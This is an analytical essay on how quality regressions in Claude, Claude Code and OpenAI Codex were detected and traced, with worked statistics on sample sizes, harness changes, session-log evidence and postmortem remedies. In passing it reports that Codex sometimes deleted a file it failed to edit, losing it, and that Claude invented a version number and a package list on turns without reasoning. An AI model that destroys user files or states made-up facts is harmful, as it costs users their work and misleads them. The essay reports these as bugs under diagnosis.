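If a fault affects a share f of requests and lowers their success rate by s points, the fleet's average success rate falls by f × s points. Anthropic's postmortem does not give s for the misrouted requests, so this example assumes a severe loss of 30 points, from 82% to 52%. The last column gives the number of test requests needed to detect the drop by the usual statistical standards.

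| Share of requests affected | Average success rate | Drop in points | Requests needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 81.76% | 0.24 | about 400,000 |
| 16% | 77.2% | 4.8 | about 1,100 |
| 100% | 52% | 30 | about 35 |

The bottom row also applies to a comparison between server pools at a single time. Sending about 35 short requests to long-context servers and 35 to ordinary ones would have revealed the fault. Detecting it in the average across all servers takes 400,000 requests before it began and 400,000 after. Sorting the results by server pool therefore reduces the number of requests needed by a factor of more than 10,000.

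However, the operator has to sort the requests the right way. Sorting by chip or by model would mostly have left the misrouted requests mixed with healthy ones. Trying every possible grouping also produces false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hundred comparisons produce about five even when nothing is wrong.

### Why the usual checks missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the models by hand, and released new versions to a small canary group first. None of this revealed the degradation users were reporting.

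Engineers checking by hand try too few prompts to catch rare faults reliably. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, an engineer who tries 50 independent prompts has a 67% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Even a misrouted prompt may get a passable answer.

Benchmarks can miss a fault because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a fault inserts a bad token in 5% of programming tasks, and Claude notices and repairs the damage nine times out of ten. The score falls by only half a point, although people watching the work see many more errors. Anthropic also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) examined one source of that noise and found that the setup of the test machines alone could move scores by several percentage points on benchmarks where a model carries out programming tasks.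 A drop of 0.24 or 0.5 points would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

The postmortem does not include canary results for these changes, but a canary judged by insensitive benchmarks would have passed. A test that sends prompts one at a time may also miss the compiler bug, because it may never create the batch sizes that trigger it. A load-balancing change that nobody expected to affect answer quality made the misrouting much worse.

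User reports contained the missing information, but they were hard to interpret. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so staff often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

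Willison noted that complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic had said it does not alter a released model's weights without changing the version number. That assurance did not cover these faults, which were in the routing and serving software. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

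### What Anthropic changed

To address the compiler bug, Anthropic switched to exact top-k selection and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. The exact method had become much more efficient, and the company accepted the small remaining loss of efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

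Anthropic's most relevant promise for detecting such faults was to run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems that serve customers. An evaluation on separate test servers doesn't pass through the faulty router, so it would miss the misrouting however many tasks it included. But even in production, only a small share of test requests would be misrouted. At the August 5 rate, a thousand independent requests a day, sent the way customers send theirs, would include about eight misrouted ones. If Anthropic recorded which server pool produced each result, it would have 35 misrouted cases within five days. Without those records, it would need 400,000 results, which would take more than a year to collect.

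More sensitive evaluations can also check individual tokens instead of finished tasks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), co-written by an Anthropic researcher, tested one way to do this. The sampler's random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so a trusted copy of the model given the same seed and text should nearly always pick the same token. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, and small rounding differences caused the mismatches. When the tokens differ, the method measures how much higher the trusted copy scored its own token than the other one, then averages over many tokens.

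The researchers simulated a bug that made the sampler ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and choose at random among the top two or the top 32. On a small Llama model, the method detected both versions. On a Qwen model, it missed the top-two version when the researchers treated output from two types of GPU as equally normal, because differences between the chips hid the fault. The method detected it when they gave more weight to rare, large disagreements. Testing on matching hardware also made the smallest faults detectable. For a company that serves one model on three kinds of chip, these results favour a separate reference for each kind over a single tolerance wide enough for all three.

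Anthropic has disclosed little about how well its remedies work. In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie described two practices on Anthropic's reliability team that address the confusion of August 2025. Engineers have Claude break an alert down by region and cloud provider, and they keep a company-wide record of major changes to compare with the time an incident began. Palcuie warned that this yields possible causes that people still have to check. The talk's examples mostly involve crashes and failed requests, which are much easier to notice than slightly worse answers.

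The next known test came in spring 2026, when changes to the software around the model led users to complain again. Anthropic wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it could "immediately confirm" that its API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. That suggests better monitoring of the serving system than in August 2025, though Anthropic did not say which checks it had used. The company's evaluations still failed at first to reproduce what users were seeing.

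## Claude Code, spring 2026: three changes to the software around the model

The complaints of spring 2026 were about Claude Code, a software harness around the Claude model. It sends the model a programmer's request with a long system prompt, then carries out the file reads, edits and commands specified in the model's replies. Each request must also include the conversation so far, because the model retains nothing between requests.

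Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, after about six weeks of complaints. Between early March and mid-April it had made three changes to the harness, and each worsened Claude's work for some or all users. Anthropic's kit for building agents and Cowork, its assistant for office work, run the same code, so they got worse too. The model's weights and the serving software had not changed.

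### Who received each change

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much Claude thinks, in text it writes for itself, before it acts. On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The lower default applied to everyone who had not chosen a level. Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

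On March 26 Anthropic released an update meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. A bug in the update kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning until Anthropic fixed it on April 10. The bug affected the same two models, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Every session under the new prompt included it until April 20. Anthropic wanted to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also received the instruction.

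These dates and conditions gave users quite different experiences.

| Type of use | Mar 4–25 | Mar 26–Apr 6 | Apr 7–9 | Apr 10–15 | Apr 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long breaks | Less thinking | Less thinking | Normal | Normal | Length limit |
| Default effort, resumes old sessions | Less thinking | Less thinking, lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Length limit |
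| High effort, resumes old sessions | Normal | Lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Length limit |
| Own software, through the API | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Two programmers comparing notes in late March could therefore disagree completely and both be right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes "wildly different symptoms" that depended on when people used the tool and which features they used. For almost a week in April, none of the three faults was active, although anyone running an old version of Claude Code would still have had the caching bug.

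Comparing replicas would not have revealed these regressions at any point. Routing presumably didn't depend on whether a session was resumed or fresh, so every replica received about the same mix of healthy and damaged requests. In the notation of the first section, the loss was all in c. Even the caching bug was therefore a shared regression from the operator's side, although most users may never have encountered it.

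Sorting by session would have worked better than sorting by server. Anthropic could have compared resumed sessions with unbroken ones, or medium effort with high. Both comparisons are biased, because people probably choose high effort for harder work, and a session resumed the next day is probably a longer job. Comparing users on the newest version of Claude Code with users who had not yet updated avoids most of that bias. It was also the only one of these comparisons that could be used for the length limit, because every session on the new version had the limit.

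### Why the model and the API tested normal

The quality of an answer from Claude Code depends on at least four things:

quality = F(w, e, r, p)

Here w stands for the weights and serving software, e for the effort setting, r for the earlier reasoning that remains in the conversation, and p for the system prompt. The three changes altered e, r and p in turn. A program that calls Claude through the API supplies all three, and Anthropic supplies only w.

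A benchmark that called Opus 4.6 through the API on March 3 and again on April 18, with effort set to high, its own prompt and the full history, would have tested the same system twice, and its scores would have differed only by noise. This is consistent with the statement by ClaudeDevs, an Anthropic account on X, that "the models themselves didn't regress", quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* But the distinction between the model and the software around it offers little comfort to a customer who pays for Claude Code. Willison (2026), who had noted the year before that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, concluded that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

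To catch a fault in the harness, a test has to run the released version of the product with the settings a new user gets. Even that test would have missed the caching bug, because automated tests don't usually pause for an hour mid-task. It would need to include a long pause or simulate one.

Some users thought the trouble went beyond the harness. In an early April discussion on the forum Hacker News, one user said that Claude had also become unusable in pi.dev, a different coding tool they had been using it through since December. Another reported the same decline in Opus 4.6 through GitHub's Copilot. These are anecdotes without measurements, but they are the right comparison because those tools use Claude's weights without any of Claude Code's changes. Anthropic's three causes therefore cannot explain them.

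### A trade-off that the tests did show

Anthropic's evaluations showed that at medium effort, Claude scored slightly lower but responded much faster on most tasks. The company considered this a good tradeoff and told users about the change in a dialog inside Claude Code. Some users missed it, including one who wrote on Hacker News that they had lost perhaps a day of work before finding the setting.

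The small drop in the average score may have hidden a much larger drop for some users. Suppose medium effort lowers scores by 1 point on the easiest 90% of tasks and by 15 points on the hardest 10%. The average falls by only 2.4 points, which may seem acceptable in exchange for speed, but someone who gives Claude only hard tasks sees a drop of 15. This is a guess, because Anthropic has not published its results by difficulty, but it would explain why the loudest complaints came from people doing difficult engineering.

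Users also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company told Axios that the change had nothing to do with compute limits (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

### The caching bug and the build that staff used

Anthropic's servers cache a processed form of each recent conversation so that the next request costs much less, and discard it after a period of inactivity to make room. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude had to process the whole conversation again anyway, so engineers decided to shorten it first by removing old reasoning. They intended this to happen once, on the first request after the break. But a bug left the deletion instruction on for the rest of the session, so every later request kept only the latest block of reasoning.

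If Claude writes one block of reasoning per turn, a healthy session would contain at least six blocks five turns after the break, and a faulty one would contain only one. The edits and commands were still in the history, but the reasons for them were gone, so Claude repeated itself and made odd choices. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared.

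The bug also made requests repeatedly miss the cache, which is much easier to measure than bad answers. A cached conversation is usable only if the new request begins with exactly the same text, as @IT's *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果* explains in an article on Claude's running costs. Each deletion changed that text, and Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses are why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An alarm on the cache hit rate of resumed sessions might have caught the bug without anyone judging the quality of an answer.

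The code had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and dogfooding, in which employees use a product before and after release. Engineers then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause because two unrelated experiments were hiding it. One, which only employees had, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

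An internal build deliberately differs from the public one so that staff can try features customers don't have yet. Any of those features may block a bug that customers see every day. If one does, employees using the internal build won't see the bug, however many of them there are. Anthropic has promised to move more of its staff to the exact public build. That would have removed the queueing experiment, but apparently not the display change, because engineers missed the bug even when they tested external builds.

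Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the related code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The bug involved the interaction between Claude Code's handling of conversations, the API and the reasoning feature, so it makes sense that a reviewer needs to see more than one repository. But this is a single known bug, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms the same reviewer would raise on sound code.

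### Testing a prompt by removing lines

The length limit went through several weeks of internal testing without any regression in the evaluations that Anthropic ran. When complaints continued, engineers tested the prompt by removal, also called ablation. They deleted one line at a time and ran the same tasks with and without it:

effect of line k = score with the full prompt − score with line k removed

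Comparing results with and without the line isolates its effect. In one evaluation, the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it in its next release.

Anthropic had also used a broader set of evaluations than before, which was probably the main reason it detected the loss. Comparing the old prompt with the new one should have shown the loss too, provided somebody ran the right evaluation. Removing lines then showed which one was responsible, which matters when several have changed together.

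Removing lines one at a time can miss effects that depend on combinations. Anthropic wrote that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines each cause the same harm, deleting either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. Testing pairs would find such cases, but a 50-line prompt needs 1,225 pair removals in addition to 50 single removals, for every model.

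Testing 50 lines on ten evaluations would produce about 25 false alarms if noise alone has a 5% chance of causing an apparent drop in each comparison. Requiring the same drop on a second model reduces that to about one, if the noise in the two models is independent. This makes the agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 more convincing than the 3% figure itself. A drop that small takes many runs to establish, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran.

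### Tracking Claude through old session logs

Three weeks before the postmortem, a customer published a more detailed record of the decline than Anthropic ever has. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, opened issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository on April 2, according to *La directrice de l'IA d'AMD critique vivement Claude Code d'Anthropic*. In the title, she called the tool unusable for complex engineering since its February updates. TechRadar quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

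The analysis is also available in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Claude did the counting and wrote the text. Although Laurenzo spoke for a team, the logs seem to come from one very heavy user, who ran many sessions at once across four software projects.

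The main measure is how many times Claude read files per edit. This fell from 6.6 in the period up to February 12 to 2.0 in the period from March 8 to 23. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user went from interrupting Claude 0.9 times per thousand tool calls to 5.9 times.

Comparing a model's current behavior with its past behavior can reveal a shared regression, but most users had no old records to compare against. On Hacker News, the user noxa, who wrote the analysis, warned under bcherny's comment that Claude Code deletes session logs after 20 days unless the user changes a setting.

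The weekly figures are more informative than the two averages.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 decides for itself how long to think |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; Claude Code starts hiding reasoning |
| March 9 | 2.2 | Reasoning hidden in all sessions |
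| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Caching bug begins |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end on April 1 |

More than four fifths of the ratio's fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had happened by the week of February 16, over two weeks before Anthropic's first change. The caching bug was present for only the last week of the logs, and Anthropic introduced the length limit after the logs ended. Anthropic's postmortem can therefore be entirely correct and still not explain the decline Laurenzo reported.

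### What the logs can show about the cause

The analysis identified the cause as a feature that hides Claude's reasoning from the user, which Anthropic introduced between March 5 and March 12. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that this was a "UI-only change" and did not reduce Claude's thinking or its thinking budget.

The logs support him on this point. Each block of reasoning comes with a signature, a string of characters whose length correlates closely with the length of the reasoning (0.971 across the 7,146 blocks where both are available). The analysis used the signatures to estimate how much Claude thought after the reasoning was hidden. The median length of the reasoning was about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. Once Claude Code hid all the reasoning, the median was 600. Thinking had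 therefore fallen by about three quarters before the reasoning was hidden, and it did not fall further afterwards.

Cherny offered two other explanations for the shorter reasoning. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model chooses how long to think on each turn, with Opus 4.6 on February 9. It had then lowered the default effort, a change he dated to March 3. The timing of adaptive thinking fits the February decline well. But noxa replied that the decline occurred with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off, which would rule out both settings as the cause.

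The change of model could also have contributed. If Cherny's date for the launch is right, most of the good period came before Opus 4.6, and no setting on Opus 4.6 restores the earlier model. A new model may read fewer files because it works less carefully, or because it can do the same work with fewer. The growing number of interruptions suggests the first explanation, but the ratio alone is not enough to distinguish them.

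Other weaknesses in the data make the size of the decline uncertain:

- The good period is small. It contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 from March 8 to 23, so a few unusual sessions could have raised the baseline. The ratio dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between its first two weeks, when by the author's own account nothing was wrong.
- The work changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March five to ten or more, across ten projects. Requests to Claude grew 80-fold. This cannot explain a drop in mid-February, but it muddies everything after it.
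- One striking figure means little. A script that looks for phrases such as "should I continue?" recorded 173 violations after March 8 and none before. But the user wrote the script in response to the bad sessions, adding phrases as they came up. A detector installed in March records zero for February whatever the model did, unless somebody runs it over the old logs.

The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy, because the estimated amount varied more by time of day in March. The most extreme hour, 1 a.m., contained 13 blocks of reasoning. Noxa believed that subscribers were getting less thinking than API customers. Another commenter asked for the same prompts to be run through a subscription and through the API, which would have tested this directly.

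Together, the logs are good evidence that Claude began to work differently for this user by mid-February, but they don't show why. To find out, someone would have to rerun saved tasks from January on the code as it was then, using both the old and new models and changing one setting at a time.

One of Cherny's later replies contains better evidence about the cause than the logs or his first answer. A different user sent him five transcripts of bad sessions. Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, but was right on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and recommended temporarily switching it off. The user did so and soon reported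 more poor results. The postmortem, published two weeks later, did not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

Benvanik's text also proposed that Anthropic monitor signals like these across all its users, which seems like a good idea whatever went wrong in February. Anthropic could count reads, edits and interruptions without anyone looking at a customer's code. With millions of sessions, it could also compare versions of Claude Code within the same week, which a single user with ten weeks of logs can't do.

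### Remedies and later changes

Besides moving staff to the public build, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, with a broad set of evaluations, and to keep removing lines from the prompt to test their effect. Instructions written for one model will go only to that model. Anthropic will gradually roll out any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a soak period in which engineers watch the new version before releasing it more widely.

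A gradual rollout would have worked well for the length limit, because engineers could have compared sessions that had it with sessions still using the old prompt. It helps less with a fault like the caching bug, unless engineers look at resumed sessions separately. The length limit lasted only four days because engineers were already investigating complaints, while the caching bug lasted fifteen. A soak period of a few days might have missed both if nobody had been suspicious. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the problems.

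Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to the complaints. In July, however, AMD announced that it would build Claude into its software development and engineering teams as part of a deal in which Anthropic will use AMD's chips (Fortune, 2026, in a separate article).

Anthropic has since lowered a default again. Opus 5.5, released on September 22, runs at medium effort by default, where Opus 5 ran at high. In Anthropic's tests, the new model at medium matches or beats the old one at high on coding and knowledge work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*. Because the model and the default changed together, a customer who compares before and after sees only their combined effect. To separate the two effects, they would have to run Opus 5.5 at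 both medium and high effort.

BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (August 2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Anthropic was running an experiment in which "high" effort behaved like the old "low" for some users of Claude Code. Such a change would be harder to detect, because a customer's logs would show the same setting throughout even though the behaviour had changed.

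Anthropic now also advises customers to test prompts by removing instructions. In September it released a command that searches prompts for instructions written for older models. It tested the command on six customer-support prompts, each with one outdated habit planted in it. @IT reports that cleaning up the prompts for Opus 5 reduced costs by 14.6% on average and raised accuracy by 5.3%. Anthropic also removed a line from a chat product's prompt that told Claude to think carefully, and found "no clear decline" in the replies. That finding depends on the quality of the evaluation, and the first evaluations of the length limit had also shown no visible decline.

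There is some evidence of more careful rollouts, though for a different product. Over two weeks in August, engineers made more than 3,000 changes to speed up the claude.ai website and desktop app. They put risky changes behind switches and released the riskiest to employees first. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that none led to a customer-facing incident or a rollback. But speed is much easier to protect than answer quality. The engineers could count processor instructions, which barely vary between runs, and automatically reject any change that raised the count.

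Claude Code has become harder to review. Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and the team believes that nobody needs to understand the whole program, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The caching bug came from an interaction between three systems, so the team now relies heavily on automated reviewers to have enough context to notice such interactions.

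## OpenAI Codex, October 2025: a search that found no single large fault

Codex is OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. On September 15, 2025, OpenAI gave it a new model, GPT-5-Codex, and around that time more users began complaining that Codex was getting worse. Anthropic eventually traced complaints from its own users to specific faults, but OpenAI found no single fault large enough to explain a steady decline. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), published on October 31, describes several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

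OpenAI's usage figures and headline product metrics had shown no problem. More people were using Codex, and using it more often, which is some evidence against a severe decline. But people may keep using a slightly worse tool, especially if they have already paid for the month. Growth alone also increases the number of complaints. If one user in a thousand complains, doubling the users doubles the complaints.

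A team of engineers spent a working week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup customers had, and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty independent switches allow over a quintillion combinations, so removing them makes a fault much easier to find. But removing many at once can fix a fault without revealing which switch caused it.

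### Comparisons across hardware

OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of hardware that served Codex and noticed slight performance problems on some older machines. It also trained models to predict hourly user retention, roughly whether people came back. The inputs included the cluster and hardware that handled requests, the Codex version, the operating system, the time of day and the user's subscription plan. The results gave some support to the evaluation findings, and OpenAI removed the older hardware. It did not publish how much worse those machines were or how many requests they had handled.

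Retention analysis needs no test tasks or correct answers, and it covers real work. Its results are probably more trustworthy for hardware than for versions, because a router assigns the hardware, while users choose when to upgrade. People on an old version may care less about Codex and be more likely to leave anyway.

Both methods compare peers, so they could reveal a local fault but not a decline shared by every cluster. OpenAI listed the time of day among the predictors it named, but not the date.

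### Comparisons across time

To look for a shared regression, OpenAI needed to compare the present with the past. It described three such comparisons.

| Comparison | Fault it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of every command-line version from 0.40 to the latest | A worse program on the user's machine | No regression reported; an improvement in 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens for equal performance |
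| Evaluations of two months of prompt changes | Worse instructions to the model | No contribution to a regression |
| Raw tokens sent to the model by API versions spanning several months | A change in the model's input | Two extra newline characters around the description of the tools |

The third method is the most sensitive because two token sequences either match or don't, so there is no noise to average out. But it doesn't show whether a difference matters. OpenAI needed further analysis to conclude that the newlines did not affect performance.

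The version tests ran old copies of the command-line program against OpenAI's current production systems. Version 0.40 therefore used October's model and servers, and any fault in those would have affected old and new versions alike, so the comparison could not reveal it.

These tests also could not show what had changed when GPT-5-Codex and automatic compaction arrived, which is about when complaints increased. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced automatic compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long, on the same day as GPT-5-Codex, and linked to the notes for version 0.36. Every version in the tests was newer than that.

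No published comparison tests September's model and serving software against October's. OpenAI had told developers in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that it would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex, but the changelog lists no such update until November 6. Evaluation scores stored since the launch could have provided the missing comparison. OpenAI probably had some, because it runs evaluations continuously, but it did not publish them.

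### The smaller faults

The clearest bug was in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and Codex sometimes switched languages in the middle of a sentence. In OpenAI's example, an explanation of some code begins in English and ends in Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to explain a general decline. But someone who ran 200 sessions would have up to a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, if each session were equally likely to be affected.

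Codex also sometimes deleted a file after failing to edit it, then tried to create it again. If the user interrupted before Codex had recreated the file, or if Codex failed to recreate it, the file was lost. An average score could easily miss such a rare event, even though it is serious for the user who loses a file. The November 6 model update made edits more reliable and destructive actions less frequent.

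Users also complained that tasks took much longer. OpenAI found that response times had generally improved, but in a few reported sessions the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent, so the retrying may have been a weakness of the new model from the start.

### How changing use can look like a worse model

When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, compaction replaces it with a summary written by the model. This lets the user continue, but the summary leaves out details, and later summaries may be based on earlier ones. If each round preserved 90% of the details that still mattered, three rounds would preserve 73% and five 59%. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises.

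The share of sessions that used compaction was also growing. This can lower the overall success rate of an unchanged model, as a rising share of long requests can. Sorting sessions by the number of compactions would reveal the cause.

It is debatable whether such a fall is a regression. Without compaction, a user who filled the context window had to start a new session, so some of the poor work late in long sessions would never have happened. Compaction can therefore lower the average quality of work while letting people do more of it. OpenAI changed its code to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations make the model less accurate.

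OpenAI found that the number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, so longer conversations may not explain the extra compaction. Perhaps more people had upgraded to versions that compact automatically. OpenAI also found that users were connecting Codex to more outside tools through MCP, a standard for such connections. Descriptions of these tools take up room in the conversation, and having more tools gives the model more options to choose between. OpenAI recommended simple setups and short conversations.

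Projects change too. In *SlopCodeBench and Code Quality Degradation*, Vaughan (2026) describes how coding agents' work deteriorates over a long task, with duplicated code and unnecessary layers building up by about the fifth stage. SlopCodeBench is a benchmark that has agents extend their own earlier code. In a second article, *SlopCodeBench and the Iterative Degradation Problem*, Vaughan points out that common benchmarks miss this deterioration because they give an agent one isolated task. Someone who began a project with Codex in September would have been working on larger and messier code by late October, so the same model could have seemed worse to them.

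A user can check for this by repeating an early task on a saved copy of the early code, in a new session without the extra tools. If Codex still does well, the later code or the setup is more likely than the model to have caused the decline.

### The fault that Fitch found

In January 2026, John Zachary Fitch, a developer outside OpenAI, found a fault that had been present throughout the October search. His *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traced it to a security measure in the command-line program that removed certain environment variables, which are settings a program passes to other programs it starts. Two of them, LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on macOS, list where to look for shared code. Without them, a program that Codex ran could fail to find a fast mathematics library and silently use a slow one, or do its calculations on the CPU instead of the GPU.

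In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, an 11.3-fold difference. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some GPU work, but gives no individual timings.

The security measure had begun on September 25 as an optional mode to protect secrets in memory, such as API keys (Bolin, 2025, in *feat: add support for CODEX_SECURE_MODE=1*). According to Fitch's timeline, OpenAI merged an always-on version on September 30 and released it the next day in version 0.43.0. Fitch opened GitHub issue 8945 on January 8, and OpenAI merged a fix on January 9.

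OpenAI's records confirm the central finding. In its fix, OpenAI cites issue 8945 and an earlier one, 8472, and accepts that removing the variables can cause significant slowdowns. It also explains that it had removed them as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. The release notes for version 0.80.0 credit Fitch and mention slowdowns of more than tenfold, but that figure apparently comes from Fitch's issue rather than a second measurement.

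The version tests covered releases from before and after this change, so in principle they could have caught it. But they would have needed to use the public release builds, because developers' debug builds skipped the security measure, and to run heavy calculations on machines that relied on the missing variables. Even then, only a test that recorded running times would reliably have shown a difference, because the slow library normally gives correct answers. OpenAI's monitoring of server response times could not measure a slow calculation on a customer's computer.

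Moving employees to the public setup would have helped only if some of them had machines like those of the affected users. In December 2025 an OpenAI engineer came close to finding the fault while investigating a crash in the same security code that occurred in release builds but not in development builds. The fix stopped the crash but left in place the code that removed the variables. The reason given in a code comment was that official Linux releases of Codex ignored such variables anyway, but the programs that Codex starts may still need them.

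The fault Fitch found cannot explain most of the complaints. They began around September 15, two weeks before version 0.43.0, and a slow mathematics library does not make the model write worse code. The fault also affected only people with particular software setups. It may have caused some of the time-limit problems, since a command that takes eleven times as long is more likely to run out of time, but there is no direct evidence that it did so in the sessions OpenAI examined.

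Fitch's account also overstates the length of the search. It describes a specialist team that investigated "for weeks" without finding the cause, but OpenAI described a search that ran from Monday to Friday. Fitch also gives no evidence that this was the main obstacle to running effective subagents, the helpers that Codex gives parts of a task to.

### What the null result supports

A failed search should lower suspicion more if the search was likely to find the fault had it existed. If an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a particular fault, and the tests would catch it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If the tests would catch it half the time, the chance falls only to about 33%. If the tests never create the conditions for the fault, the chance stays at 50%.

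Given OpenAI's tests, a large regression in the command-line program or the prompts is unlikely, at least for versions since 0.40 and the kinds of tasks tested. The tests are much weaker evidence about rare user environments, as Fitch's discovery confirmed, or about a decline in the model or servers that affected everyone. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks or the scores, so outsiders cannot calculate how small a regression the tests could have detected.

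The 10% reduction in token use at version 0.45 is a useful check, because the evaluations detected a change that engineers already expected. But quality had stayed the same, so this doesn't show that the evaluations could detect a drop in quality. Evaluating a version that OpenAI had deliberately made slightly worse would have been a better test of the method.

*Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later study in which upgrading the software around a model changed quality unpredictably. Codex could pass these version tests and still get worse in a later release, so OpenAI would need to repeat them. It did at least set up a permanent team to monitor how well Codex works in practice.

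Null results are also easy to misreport. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Codex Performance Degradation* said the investigation highlighted "measurable declines in code generation accuracy" over time, but OpenAI had published no such measurement.

### Complaints as evidence

Complaints, not OpenAI's own metrics, prompted this search, and user reports led engineers to real problems. Anthropic also relied on user reports. Such reports can also come quickly. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged on May 15, 2026, that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours. He declared the fix complete the next day.

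But similar complaints keep appearing. Threads on OpenAI's forum include *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month or so* and *GPT-5.4 in Codex Feels Degraded*. In *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a user of GPT-5.5 describes a "honeymoon phase" after each release, followed by slow decline. If people complain about every model, another complaint is only weak evidence of a new fault. In terms of odds:

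odds of a fault after the complaint = odds before × P(complaint if there is a fault) / P(complaint if there is none)

In a hypothetical example, if 10% of weeks have a fault, and general complaints appear in 95% of those weeks and 80% of healthy ones, then seeing such complaints raises the probability of a fault only from 10% to 12%. A report of Korean in the middle of an English answer is much more informative. If such a report is 20 times as likely in a week with a fault as in a healthy one, it raises the probability from 10% to 69%.

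A complaint is more useful when it includes details that engineers can investigate. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, one user reported that steps in a demonstration had gone from 2 minutes to 20 after an update the day before. Another post included logs in which Codex, apparently unable to update its plan, repeatedly ran a command that just prints text, with messages such as "This is the last warning". By contrast, the complaint about GPT-5.4 called the model "dumb as a rock", and the first reply asked for an example.

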